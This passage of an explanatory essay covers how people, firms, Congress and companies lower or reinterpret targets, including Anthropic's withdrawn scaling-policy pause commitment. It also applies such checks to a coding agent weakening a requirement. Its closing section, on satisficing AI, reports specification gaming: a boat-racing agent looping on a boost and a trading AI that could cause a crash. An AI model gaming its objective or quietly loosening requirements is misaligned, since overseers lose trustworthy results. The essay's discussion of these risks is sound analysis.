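|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 77 | 263 | Not asked | Early goal | 213 |
| Late | 87 | Not asked | 229 | Late goal | 190 |
| Revise0 | 82 | 281 | 234 | Original goal | 224 |
| Revise1 | 80 | 275 | 250 | Revised goal | 246 |

Kaiser and colleagues expected people to set higher goals when the effort was still some days away. The average goal was 34 tables (0.23 standard deviations) higher in Early than in Late. The difference was significant once they allowed for counting speed, which had improved with practice and tended to raise the late goals. In the two Revise groups, the average goal fell by 36 tables, also 0.23 standard deviations. About 45% of these participants lowered their goal, by an average of 111 tables, while 36% kept it and 19% raised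 it.

People in these groups revised their goals before the main task started, so none of them had failed at it. The researchers also found no evidence that new information about the task or unexpected demands on people's time explained the reductions. The models in which targets follow performance do not cover this kind of lowering, because getting closer to the start of the work seems to be enough to make people lower their goals.

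The evidence on effort was mixed. Participants in Early completed 23 more tables than those in Late, but the difference was not statistically significant (effect size 0.17). The researchers calculated that reliably detecting a difference of that size would take at least 900 people. Participants in Revise1 completed 57 more tables than those in Late, a statistically significant difference (effect size 0.40). Both groups saw on screen the goal they had set a few minutes before, but only the Revise1 group had also set one five days earlier.

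Participants did about the same amount of work in Revise0, which openly invited them to revise their goals, as in Early, which did not (a difference of 0.08 standard deviations). Both treatments displayed the original goal. Displaying the revised goal instead, in Revise1, also made no clear difference (0.15 standard deviations from Revise0). People in Early may have revised their goals without being asked. Of the 64 who answered a later survey, 20 said they had privately lowered their goal, by 62 tables on average, which accounts for nearly all of their average shortfall of 66 tables from the original goal.

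Kaiser and colleagues infer that people still worked partly toward the early goal after lowering it. People in the Revise groups fell only about 7 tables short of their revised goals on average, while those in Late fell 39 short of their goals. The early goal did not seem to work by keeping the revised goal high, since revised goals averaged 242 tables, not significantly more than the average goal of 229 in Late. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Set Goals Are Effective Self-Regulation Tools* (Kaiser, Koch and Nafziger, 2021), concluded more firmly that early goals raise effort. The later, more cautious conclusion fits the results better, because the evidence depends heavily on one comparison between groups of about 80 men.

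### Rewards for reaching a self-chosen goal

A reward for reaching a goal gives people another reason to choose an easy one. Gonzalez-Jimenez, Dalton and Noussair (2019), in *The Dark Side of Monetary Bonuses*, tested this with 161 students, who also counted zeros, in six five-minute rounds. In two of the four groups, students earned 20 cents per table and set a goal for each round. In one of these groups, they also earned a bonus of 20 cents times the goal if they reached it. A student with a 60% chance of completing 10 tables and a 90% chance of completing 8 would have an expected bonus of $1.20 (60% of $2.00) with a goal of 10 and $1.44 (90% of $1.60) with a goal of 8. In the researchers' model, people who are averse enough to losses lower their goals when they could miss a bonus, and then produce less because the lower goals motivate them less.

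Over the six rounds, students set goals totaling 48.8 tables on average without the bonus and 37.5 with it. They completed 47.6 tables without it and 42.9 with it. The difference in goals is clear, but the difference in output is only borderline significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.07. A regression in the paper gives a much more significant result, but it assumes that the variance in output is about equal to the mean, and in these two groups the variance was more than four times the mean. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that bonuses can make people cautious than that caution reduces their output.

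Rezaei, Sonnabend and Westbrock (2025), in *Overconfidence and Goal-Setting*, found a case where more cautious goals may help. They ran a field experiment with 2,729 first-year students in microeconomics and mathematics courses at two European universities. After the midterm exams, one group set a goal for the final exam, a second set a goal and was offered a reward for reaching it, and a control group set no goal. The reward was a better chance of winning a prize of up to €100, worth about €2 per student on average. Among students who set a goal without a reward and took the exam, more than 60% missed their goal.

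The reward lowered the average goal by 5.4 points, from 66.1 out of 100. Students with rewarded goals scored 1.8 points higher in the exam than the control group, a significant difference. They also scored 1.2 points higher than students with unrewarded goals. This second difference matters more for the case for lower goals, but it was not significant. In the microeconomics course, students with rewarded goals reported attending about 5 percentage points more of their classes than either other group.

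The effect of setting goals differed between groups of students. The researchers treated men whose parents had gone to university as the most confident group, because they set the most ambitious goals relative to their results. With an unrewarded goal, these men scored 3.5 points lower than similar men in the control group, who set no goal. Adding a reward raised their scores by 3.1 points, to about the level of the control group. Other students scored 3.2 points higher with a goal than without one, whether or not they could earn a reward. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that confident students may avoid studying when an ambitious goal threatens their self-image, because trying and failing would be more painful than not trying.

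The two experiments with rewards seem to conflict, but their students' goals were not equally realistic to begin with. In the counting task, goals without a bonus were close to actual output, and the bonus lowered them to about five tables below it. In the exam study, goals were too high for most students, so lowering them brought them closer to what students could achieve. This suggests that lowering a goal helps when it was unrealistic and does harm when it was about right. Neither experiment tests this directly, however, because the rewards also gave people a new reason to reach their goals. Students offered a reward in the exam study also spent 22 seconds longer on the goal question, so more careful thought may have contributed.

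People who set a lower goal aren't necessarily happier when they reach it. In an investment task in *On Averting Negative Emotion*, participants chose a target return between 0% and 20%. Among those who heard only how their investment had performed, people who met a low goal were more disappointed than people who met a high one, with average ratings of 5.42 and 3.14. The low-goal group seem to have judged the result by a higher standard than the one they had chosen. The researchers did not find this difference among participants who were also reminded of their goal, but the test of whether the reminder changed the effect of the goal was not significant. Participants also chose their own goals, so cautious people may havechosen low goals and also been harder to please.

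### Beyond students and short tasks

University students took part in about 92% of the studies in the meta-analysis, and most of those studies recorded participants' goals only twice. Two measurements can show that people lowered their goals after a failure, but not whether a series of small reductions adds up to the erosion that Meadows described. Detecting that erosion would require following the same people through many rounds, ideally with some of them holding their goals fixed.

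The averages also mix differences between people with changes within one person. Students who habitually set unrealistic goals may lower them more than others do, which can produce a strong correlation even if each student reacts little to a particular failure. Grades are also a limited measure because a student who already has an A can't aim higher. The meta-analysis doesn't show how often people who lower a goal later abandon it, because it excluded studies of giving up. Theobald and colleagues also did not examine whether lowering a goal changes later performance, which is what makes eroding goals dangerous in the models.

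Most of these goals were also the participants' own, and missing one had few consequences for anyone else. A manager who wants to lower a sales target, by contrast, may have to persuade superiors first.

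## How organizations adjust their targets

*Setting the Bar* (Keum and Eggers, 2018) describes Cyert and March's behavioral theory of the firm, in which an organization's targets come out of bargaining between units that compete for money and have conflicting preferences. Nobody has enough information to work out the best possible result, so the units rely on the organization's past results and those of its peers.

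Suppose a chain of hardware stores earned a 10% return on its assets last year, while similar chains earned 12%. Its managers settle on 11% as this year's target. If the chain earns at least that, they carry on as before. If it earns only 8% because the paint department lost money, they first try new paint suppliers or prices. If that fails, they look at other departments and new locations, and they also consider a lower target for next year. The search ends when they find a plan they expect will meet the target. Researchers call this problemistic search because a problem sets it off. A chain that already earns 11% may therefore never look for the change that would bring in 15%.

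### Search, risk and survival

A shortfall leads managers to search for a solution to the problem. Later researchers drew on prospect theory to predict that it also makes them take more risks. In that theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice, people gamble more readily to escape a loss than to make a gain. The prediction follows if managers treat any result below the target as a loss.

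March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers who face possible bankruptcy shift their attention from their usual target to the level of profit the company needs to survive. For example, a company with a profit target of 100 might have to choose between a safe plan that yields 90 and a gamble with equal chances of 60 and 110. The gamble yields less on average (85), but it is the only way to reach the target. If the company goes bankrupt when profit falls below 70, the gamble has an even chance of bankrupting it, and managers focused on survival will choose the safe plan. In effect, they lower the target from 100 to 70 in one step, and a profit of 90 becomes a success.

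In *Driven by aspirations, but in what direction?*, Kuusela, Keil and Maula (2017) point out that researchers have often confused taking risks with making changes, though a company can do one without the other. They studied acquisitions and divestments by 530 American information and communications companies from 1992 to 2014. Companies slightly below their aspiration level tended to buy other businesses, while those far below it tended to sell some of their own. Spare funds made companies more likely to acquire and less likely to divest.

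The researchers think companies that fall far short of their targets buy fewer businesses and sell more of their own because they are usually short of money. Verisign, an internet company that had often bought others, fell well short of its expected profits in 2008. It almost stopped making acquisitions and sold several businesses over that year and the next. A company that shrinks this way has not necessarily lowered its target, since it may still aim for the same rate of return.

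### Studies of recorded targets

*Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992) compared three models of how groups set their targets over time. The groups acted as the top managers of simulated companies.

| Model | How a group sets its next target |
|---|---|
| Rational expectations | It makes the best forecast it can from everything it knows, so its errors average zero and follow no pattern |
| Adaptive expectations | It corrects its last forecast by a fraction of the error |
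| Attainment discrepancy | It starts from its last target and adjusts for the gap between performance and that target |

The last two models use nearly the same arithmetic, but a target is what people want rather than a forecast of what they expect. The attainment discrepancy model therefore usually includes a constant, like the earlier optimism term *c*, that allows targets to stay above results. Lant found that this model gave the most robust description of the groups' targets, which did tend to be optimistic. The changes in targets were not always small, so the smooth curves of the basic equation simplify what the groups did.

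Lant also found that learning of this kind may eventually lead to the same behavior as rational choice. In the basic equation, if sales stay at 80, the target approaches 80, which is also the best forecast. After enough time in a stable market, an observer could not tell from the targets alone whether managers had followed a simple rule or calculated carefully.

In *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, Mezias, Chen and Murphy repeated the test with field data from one company. As in the laboratory, both the previous target and the attainment discrepancy had significant positive effects on the next target. Units tended to have higher targets if their previous targets were higher or if they had beaten them.

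The researchers added a third variable, a unit's performance minus that of comparable units, and found that it had a negative effect on the unit's next target. They had predicted this, reasoning that managers expect similar units to perform similarly and try to reduce the differences. Suppose two branches both have a target of 100, and one sells 120 while the other sells 80. If the next target moved halfway toward each branch's own result, the targets would be 110 and 90. If comparable branches sold 100 on average and the comparison has a weight of −0.25, the stronger branch's target falls by 5 to 105, and the weaker one's rises by 5 to 95. Comparison therefore limits how far a struggling branch's target falls, as long as the other branches are doing well.

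These estimates don't prove that missing a target causes the next one to be lower. If managers know that a large employer is leaving town, they may expect poor sales this year and next, and would lower the target even if they ignored the shortfall. The study also covers only one organization.

### Who sets the target, and who gains from a low one

In the equations, targets follow results automatically, but managers can influence targets and have reasons to push them up or down. A chief executive who misses a target can lose pay or even the job, and can face closer supervision from the board, which is a reason to keep targets low. But investors, lenders and head offices also use targets to decide where to put their money, and a low target may attract too little funding.

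Keum and Eggers tested the balance between these motives with 5,952 annual earnings-per-share forecasts that American companies published between 2002 and 2012. They treated each forecast as a public target and subtracted actual earnings from it. A positive result meant the company had missed its target, which they took as a sign of ambition. Companies missed 44% of the time.

The researchers expected more ambitious targets from companies with a lot of debt, which need to impress lenders, and from companies with large institutional shareholders, who tend to be patient after a miss. Small institutional shareholders sell quickly on bad news, so they should make managers more cautious. The results fit all three predictions, although the one for debt was only borderline significant when the researchers tested all three together. In that test, an extra 10 percentage points of debt relative to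 assets went with a forecast about 1.7 cents per share higher relative to earnings. The forecast was about 3 cents higher for the same increase in ownership by large institutions, and about 2.5 cents lower for the same increase in ownership by small ones.

These effects are small compared with the standard deviation of the gap between forecast and earnings, which was 50 cents. The measure is also indirect, since a company with heavy debt may miss its forecast because its business did worse than expected rather than because it aimed high. Keum and Eggers accept that a single miss proves little, but argue that across thousands of forecasts, ambitious targets should be missed more often.

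A manager can also keep future targets low by performing below capacity now. Success this year raises next year's target, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. The incentive to hold back can be strong. Suppose a sales manager earns a bonus of $1 for every unit sold above the target and loses $1 for every unit below it. If *a* = 0.25 in the basic equation, selling one more unit this year raises next year's target by 0.25, and each later target by three quarters of the increase before it. These increases add up to 1, so the extra unit earns $1 now and costs $1 in later bonuses.

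Most people prefer money sooner. If the manager values each year's dollar at 90% of the previous year's, the later losses are worth about 69 cents today, and the extra unit still gains the manager 31 cents. That may be too little to justify a hard month's work. A manager who expects to leave soon has less reason to hold back, because a successor will face the higher target.

Basing targets partly on other units' results weakens the ratchet. If the target gives equal weight to the manager's results and those of comparable units (*a* and *s* both 0.25), one extra sale raises later targets by a total of 0.5 instead of 1. Without discounting, the manager keeps half the bonus. The benefit disappears if the managers of all the units agree to hold back. The past results of a unit that has held back also understate what it could achieve.

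### Deficit targets that Congress could rewrite

In December 1985, with the US federal deficit at $212 billion, Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a lower deficit limit for each year and required a balanced budget by 1991. If the projected deficit was too high, automatic spending cuts would follow. The Systems Thinker's *Drifting Goals* describes these limits as an attempt to place the standard outside the system that kept producing deficits, where political pressure could not weaken it.

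The Supreme Court struck down the mechanism for the automatic cuts in 1986, and the limits proved harder to meet than Congress had expected. In September 1987, Congress repaired the mechanism but also raised the limits and postponed the balanced budget by two years. The table shows both sets of limits in billions of dollars, from the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

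| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 108 | 144 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 |
| 1992 | – | 28 |
| 1993 | – | 0 |

The new schedule still lowered the deficit limit by $36 billion in most years, as the earlier one had, but by only $8 billion for 1989. Even the easier limits were too low to meet. The Congressional Budget Office put the 1989 deficit at $152 billion. By October 1990 the White House budget office was projecting a $147.3 billion deficit for 1991, against a limit of $64 billion. The law would have required cuts of 34.7% in the defense programs it covered and 31.6% in the others.

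Congress and President George H. W. Bush instead agreed on a five-year plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion. A new law replaced the fixed deficit limits with caps on part of federal spending and a rule that new tax cuts and benefits must not add to the deficit. The deficit limits formally remained, but officials could adjust them for changes in the economy.

The second change is easier to defend than the first, though both look like slippage. The new rules held Congress responsible for the laws it passed, which it could control, rather than for the deficit, which depends partly on recessions and interest rates. The threat of automatic cuts had also helped produce the agreement, and Senator Phil Gramm, who co-wrote the law, later said that was its purpose. But the limits had encouraged false economies. The law measured success by a projection for a single year, so selling an asset counted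 as progress even if it did nothing for later budgets. Senator Pete Domenici, who supported the law, admitted to the Los Angeles Times (1989) that in struggling to meet one year's targets, "we end up making things worse down the road."

Congress wrote the limits, had to meet them, and could change them, so they were an external constraint on the budget process only as long as Congress chose to keep them.

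### Emissions targets that disappeared

Companies that set their own climate targets have even more freedom. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced what happened to the targets of 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The study used companies' reports to CDP, an organization that collects environmental data, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions.

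The researchers counted 633 companies (61%) that met the target and 88 (8.5%) that missed it. The other 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning it and had not disclosed the outcome by 2021. The pandemic does not explain most of these disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020. Where the researchers could calculate the outcome from a company's emissions, 63% of the vanished targets would have been missed. If the same was true of all 320, the real failure rate was about 28%, more than three times the reported rate.

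Some of the companies may have had good reasons for dropping the target. Jiang and colleagues think some quietly removed a target they were likely to miss and others replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. On average, the companies that dropped targets cut their emissions about as much as those that met them. Finnair shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of case apart. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements that year. It had two new targets, to cut its carbon emissions roughly in half by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. These were more ambitious but had later deadlines, and readers of the statements did not learn whether Finnair had met the old target.

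Jiang and colleagues found little to discourage companies from doing this. Only three of the 88 failures received media coverage. The researchers detected no significant effect of failure on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals, although with 88 companies they could have missed a small one. Media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved when the companies announced the targets. The researchers thus found a reward for setting ambitious climate targets but no penalty for missing them, whereas earnings targets carry both.

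Disclosure by itself may make matters worse. All three companies in the news had admitted the failure in their own reports. In the days around the coverage, shares in two of them, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by 5.8% and 4.2% relative to what the market would predict. Two cases can't establish that the coverage caused the falls, but the researchers worry that the public may punish honest companies more than those that say nothing. Targets also disappeared more often in countries that required environmental disclosure, perhaps because dropping a target there harms a company less than missing it. Companies whose emissions received more press attention were less likely to let a target disappear.

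### A safety commitment that Anthropic withdrew

The AI company Anthropic announced its change itself. From 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause developing and releasing more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment. It kept the protections already in use, turned some of the stricter future requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and promised regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

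Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It said it could have defined those requirements to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, add that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. They also note that an earlier version of the policy already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They worry that the change makes the release of dangerously capable models more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their own policies, but on balance they prefer an open change to a commitment the company would not have kept.

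Critics reply that other people had relied on the commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomes the honesty but argues that Anthropic broke promises and that people should trust it less as a result. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka still thinks the old policy was unworkable and that it was right to abandon it. In November 2026 *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, accused the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", though Anthropic had announced the February change publicly.

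On November 30 Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay shows that the company can still slow down without the old commitment, but outsiders can't predict a voluntary delay as they could have predicted one triggered by a fixed threshold.

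### When nobody recorded the target

In all three public cases, anyone can compare the old target with the new one. Researchers who study companies usually can't, so they estimate a company's target from its past results and those of its industry, then test whether companies below the estimate behave differently. According to Keum and Eggers, only two earlier studies had observed organizations' targets directly, one by Mezias, Chen and Murphy and the other by Washburn and Bromiley.

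Researchers can't tell from an estimated target whether a company lowered its real one. Suppose a board wants a 10% return every year, but the company's return drops from 10% to 6% and stays there for four years. A researcher who applies the basic equation with *a* = 0.25 will estimate that the target has fallen to about 7.3%, because the equation moves the estimate toward recent returns even if the board's target hasn't changed. If the company then earns 8%, the researcher will classify it as successful, while the board still sees a shortfall of two points.

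Keum and Eggers's data suggest that such estimates can be far from companies' stated targets. Managers' published forecasts had a correlation of 0.95 with actual earnings, compared with 0.66 for estimates from a company's own three-year trend and 0.41 for estimates from its industry. If all three figures come from the same set of companies, the correlation with the published forecasts can be at most about 0.86 for the trend estimates and 0.67 for the industry estimates. Part of the difficulty is deciding which companies are comparable. Kuusela and colleagues matched each company with similar ones instead of using the industry average, which gives a better comparison but doesn't show which companies the managers had in mind.

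Even if the estimate of a company's target is accurate, a company below it may take more risks because it missed the target, or because poor results have changed which options are worth pursuing. Keum and Eggers report that Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, used a computer model to show that companies that simply maximize could produce the same patterns of risk-taking. Those patterns are therefore weak evidence that a target guided the companies at all.

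It is even harder to establish whether lowering a target harms an organization later. In *Drifting the goals archetype*, Bagodi and Mahanty (2021) used a system dynamics model to study service in the Indian motorcycle and scooter industry. They found that managers who took corrective action without lowering their goals did better in the long run. But because the study simulates the eroding-goals pattern, this result depends on how strongly the model links effort to the goal. A field test would need records of companies' targets, and some of those companies would need to have lowered their targets for reasons unrelated to how well they expected to perform.

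## Reinterpreting a target instead of lowering it

Even a target that everyone can look up leaves room for interpretation. Disney hired Michael Eisner as chief executive in 1984, when it faced corporate raiders, unhappy board members and a weak share price. *Reluctant to change* (Audia and Brion, 2006) opens with an exchange from twenty years later, in which a *USA Today* interviewer suggested that Disney was in the same position again and asked Eisner why it shouldn't make the same kind of change. Eisner replied that Disney now had the leading sports network, theme parks around the world and a stronger balance sheet than ever. He judged the company by these other measures rather than proposing a lower target for the share price.

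Jordan and Audia (2012), in *Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback*, explain such responses with a model in which managers judge results in one of two modes. In problem-solving mode, a manager sets the standard beforehand, compares the result with it, and looks for a remedy if the result falls short. Cyert and March assumed that managers behave this way. In self-enhancing mode, the manager wants to keep seeing themselves as competent, and revises the standard after learning the result so that the result looks acceptable. The manager may sincerely believe that it is acceptable.

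The model describes three ways to revise the standard. Take the chain of hardware stores that aimed for an 11% return and earned 8%.

- **Giving more weight to goals that went well.** Suppose the chain's plan gave the return 80% of the weight and customer satisfaction 20%. The return reached 73% of its target and satisfaction reached 110%, so the year scores 80% overall. If the managers now decide that satisfaction deserves 75% of the weight, the same year scores just over 100%.
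- **Restating the goal more abstractly.** The managers say that what they really wanted was to build a strong business. An 8% return clearly misses a target of 11%, but almost any year offers some evidence of a strong business, such as loyal staff or a promising new store.
- **Comparing the result with an imagined worse one.** The managers say that the return would have been 4% if they hadn't closed two stores, which makes 8% a success. Nobody can observe the year in which the stores stayed open.

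In all three cases, the managers see no problem and so have no reason to search for a solution. Cyert and March's managers would start by examining the paint department, but self-enhancing managers revise the standard instead. Reinterpretation can also remove the whole shortfall at once. Under the basic adjustment rule with *a* = 0.25, the chain's next target would be 10.25%, and another return of 8% would still miss it by 2.25 points. With reinterpretation, the written target may stay at 11%, so the chain's records would show no change.

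### Business schools and their rankings

In *Members' Responses to Organizational Identity Threats*, Elsbach and Kramer (1996) studied how business schools reacted to a 1992 ranking by *Business Week*. They interviewed 43 people at eight schools in the top 20, including deans, professors, student editors and public relations directors. Some schools that had long considered themselves elite had placed outside the top five or ten.

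People at these schools tended to emphasize categories that the ranking ignored and their school would have done well in. A Berkeley administrator complained that the magazine "just didn't look at the right measures", according to Emory University's *Finding the right pond; key to surviving identity threats*, and someone at Carnegie Mellon said it had overlooked how innovative their program was. How much people relied on this tactic depended on how badly the ranking clashed with their view of the school.

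Their complaints had some basis. *Business Week* surveyed recent graduates and corporate recruiters, while most earlier rankings relied on reputation, such as deans' opinions of a school's research. A school that had always put research first could object without inventing a new priority. Interviews held after the ranking can't show what the same people would have said if their school had come first.

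Some of the answers may also have been meant for outsiders. What schools tell the public is a poor guide to how they judge themselves. In *Strategic Disclosure*, Luca and Smith (2014) looked at the websites of 240 MBA programs and found that the top schools were the least likely to display their rankings.

### When a secondary measure becomes important

Audia and Brion tested the first strategy with 89 students, who played the manager of a radio station. The students read that the station's share of listeners was the most critical measure of performance and that advertisers relied less on how long people listened. A station needed a share of at least 5%, and the norm for listening time was 10 hours a week. Each student learned that the share had either fallen from 5% to 1% or risen to 9%, and that listening time had either fallen from 10 hours to 2 or risen to 18. The students then decided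 what percentage of the program schedule to change.

| Audience share | Change when listening time fell | Change when listening time rose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell to 1% | 56% | 38% | 18 points |
| Rose to 9% | 31% | 21% | 10 points |

The behavioral theory of the firm predicts a larger difference in the second row, because managers who have met their main target turn to whatever else is going wrong. Self-enhancement predicts a larger difference in the first row, where managers can use good listening figures to excuse a poor share. If managers always gave listening time the same weight, the two differences would be equal.

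Only the 18-point difference was statistically significant, and Audia and Brion take this as support for self-enhancement. But the usual test of whether the two differences differ from each other found no significant effect. They reply that this test is weak at detecting the pattern they predicted. Even so, the figures could come from students giving listening time the same modest weight throughout, which would produce a difference of about 14 points in each row.

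Other results from the experiment support self-enhancement more directly. Several days earlier, the students had compared themselves with their peers on 42 qualities. When the share was low, good listening figures reduced the amount of change by 25 points among students who thought highly of themselves, and by a statistically insignificant 8 points among the rest. A fixed weight for listening time would not explain this difference, though each group had only 9 to 12 students.

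The researchers also asked which measure had mattered more in the students' own assessments. Among those with a poor share and good listening figures, 71% treated listening time as at least equal to share, despite the instructions. In the other three groups, 50% did. The difference was significant, but many students in those three groups also departed from the stated priorities, without getting a more flattering result.

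In *Motivated Belief Updating and Rationalization of Information*, Drobner and Goerg (2022) similarly found that people who received more negative information about their rank on an intelligence test played down how much the test mattered to their self-image.

Audia and Brion then looked for the same pattern in eight American makers of hard disk drives, using 88 yearly observations up to 1999. They treated revenue growth as the main goal and profitability as the secondary one, and used the previous year's figure as the aspiration level for each. When revenue growth was below that level, companies with improved profitability introduced fewer new products than companies that fell short on both. Audia and Brion put the difference at about 35% by subtracting one estimated multiplier from the other, but dividing them gives 30%. When revenue growth was above the aspiration level, profitability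 had no detectable effect on new product introductions.

The field result also has a more ordinary explanation. A company whose sales and profits are both getting worse is in more trouble than one whose profits are improving, and may need new products more urgently. The researchers also had to infer that these companies cared more about growth than profit, based on industry accounts and on share prices, which correlated with growth (.28) but not significantly with profitability.

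### Choosing weaker companies for comparison

Managers who judge their results against other companies can also change which companies they use. Audia, Brion and Greve (2015), in *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations*, ran two experiments on this choice. Participants played the chief executive of a fictitious waste company and chose which companies to compare it with. Some were similar to theirs and performed better, which made them informative, while others were less similar and performed worse, which made them flattering.

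Most people chose the informative companies. Participants whose own company was doing badly chose the flattering ones more often, but IESE's *To promote change, take off the rose-colored glasses* (2016) notes that only a minority of them did so. Those who did were less likely to see their results as a failure or to change strategy. In the second experiment, the researchers used a questionnaire and an exercise to put some participants in a self-enhancing frame of mind, and these participants chose flattering comparisons more often than those primed to assess themselves accurately. This is better evidence about motive than the radio study, because the researchers varied the motive themselves and the participants had no audience to impress.

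Real executives usually have an audience and money at stake. In *CEO Power and Nonconforming Reference Group Selection*, Audia, Rousseau and Brion (2022) examined the annual reports that American companies file with regulators. Some companies compare their performance with an independent index, others with a group of companies they picked themselves. Investors and analysts penalize companies for picking their own group. Companies with powerful chief executives were nonetheless more likely to do so, especially when performance was low. Their chief executives also received higher pay, again especially when performance was low, so a wish for money could explain the choice as well as a wish to feel competent.

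### What encourages and restrains it

Researchers have tested some of the conditions under which they expect self-enhancement, and only proposed others.

| Condition | Expected effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | More self-enhancement | An experiment on comparison companies; annual reports of companies with powerful chief executives |
| Good results on some measures and bad on others | More | The radio and disk-drive studies; a study of large American companies |
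| Flattery of the chief executive | More | Surveys of executives and directors |
| A powerful chief executive | More | Field studies that disagree about some kinds of power |
| Scrutiny by shareholders and analysts | Less | One field study |
| True result about to come out | Less | One experiment on beliefs about one's own rank |
| Vague goals | More | Indirect, from studies of how people rate themselves |
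| Having to justify a decision beforehand | Less | Proposed |
| Having to justify it only after a bad result | More | Proposed |
| Belief that ability is fixed | More | Proposed |

Audia and Brion review the evidence on vague goals. In one study, students rated themselves more generously on class participation, which is open to interpretation, than on attendance, which isn't. Having many goals also makes reinterpretation easier, because at least one has probably gone well. *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes a study of S&P 1500 companies. Those doing poorly overall made smaller changes to their resource allocation if they were diversified and had "bright spots", meaning products or regions that did well. Audia expects managers to stop reinterpreting when almost every measure is bad, because they want outsiders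 to believe their account.

As a remedy, Audia and Greve (2021) suggest in *Organizational Learning from Performance Feedback* that investors and other stakeholders state precisely what they want and in what order of importance. This may not be enough by itself. In the radio experiment, the instructions ranked the two measures explicitly, and at least half the students reordered them anyway, although nobody enforced the ranking.

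The effect of accountability probably depends on its timing. Audia and Brion propose that managers who expect questions before they act will think more realistically, while those questioned only after something has gone wrong will defend themselves. An experiment summarized in FernUni Schweiz's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* fits the first half of this proposal. Participants interpreted information about their rank neutrally when they expected to learn their true rank soon, and optimistically when they did not. In the study of annual reports, scrutiny from shareholders and analysts weakened the link between a chief executive's power and the use of self-picked comparison groups.

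The evidence on power itself is mixed. Blagoeva, Mom and colleagues (2019), in *Problem-solving or self-enhancement?*, found that when a company's results were good but its prospects poor, it did less research and development if its chief executive had power from formal position, share ownership or expertise, and more if the power came from prestige. *Negative performance feedback, CEO power and internationalization*, a study of 462 newly listed companies, instead groups formal position with prestige as kinds of power that favor solving the problem. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they looked at different decisions and different kinds of bad news, but it is too simple to say that powerful executives make excuses.

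Flattery may do more lasting harm. *Set up for a Fall* draws on surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. It finds that chief executives whose colleagues flatter and agree with them more tend to change strategy less after poor results. It also finds that poor performance then tends to persist and that the chief executive may become more likely to lose their job.

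### Telling learning from excuses

A change of priorities after a bad result can also be honest learning. If the hardware chain discovered during the year that dissatisfied customers almost never come back, it had a good reason to give satisfaction more weight, whatever happened to the return. Similarly, Congress had a defensible reason for replacing its deficit limits in 1990.

One way to check is to ask whether the managers would have accepted the new standard before they knew the result. Their memory is unreliable here, so the chain could give someone else the new evidence about customers, without the financial results, and ask how to weight the two goals. If that person also chooses about 75% for satisfaction, the change is probably sound. This check allows for real discoveries because the person sees the new evidence.

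We can also check whether the managers keep the new standard when it gives them a lower score. Suppose that next year the return reaches 110% of its target and satisfaction only 80%. The old weights give a score of 104%, and the new ones 87.5%. Managers who believe in the new weights will call this a bad year. If the managers go back to the old weights without a new reason, they are probably choosing whichever standard they pass.

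This second check needs several decisions or many people. In the radio experiment, 15 of the 21 students with a poor share and good listening figures raised the importance of listening time. Ten or 11 of the 21 would have done so anyway at the rate seen in the other groups. The other four or five may have been making excuses, but we can't tell from the data which students they were.

The reason a manager gives also matters. A poor result can justify openly lowering a target because it can be evidence that the target is out of reach, as in the bandit task, but it is rarely evidence that the target was unimportant. A more abstract goal, such as "a strong business", can reveal a problem only if the managers can name a result that would have counted as failure. A claim that things could have been worse is more credible if somebody forecast the worse outcome before the year began, or if similar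 chains that kept their stores open earned about 4%.

None of these checks requires knowing whether anyone was protecting their self-image, so they also apply to the reasons a coding agent gives for weakening a requirement. Managers who have changed a standard honestly can make all the checks easier by reporting the result under both the old standard and the new one. The hardware chain's managers would then tell the owners that the year scored 80% under the plan the owners approved and just over 100% under the weights the managers now prefer, and the owners could decide which to use.

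## Whether satisficing makes an AI system safer

Researchers have proposed designing some AI systems to satisfice, which means stopping once a result is good enough. Such a system might be safer than a maximizer, which always looks for the highest score.

The argument starts from the difficulty of writing down everything that matters. *New paper* (2015), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summary of Jessica Taylor's work there, gives the example of an AI system tasked with making money on the stock market. If its objective leaves out market crashes, the system has no reason to avoid causing one. Such an objective is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Simple systems already exploit such gaps. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes an agent trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which circled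 in one spot to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of completing the race.

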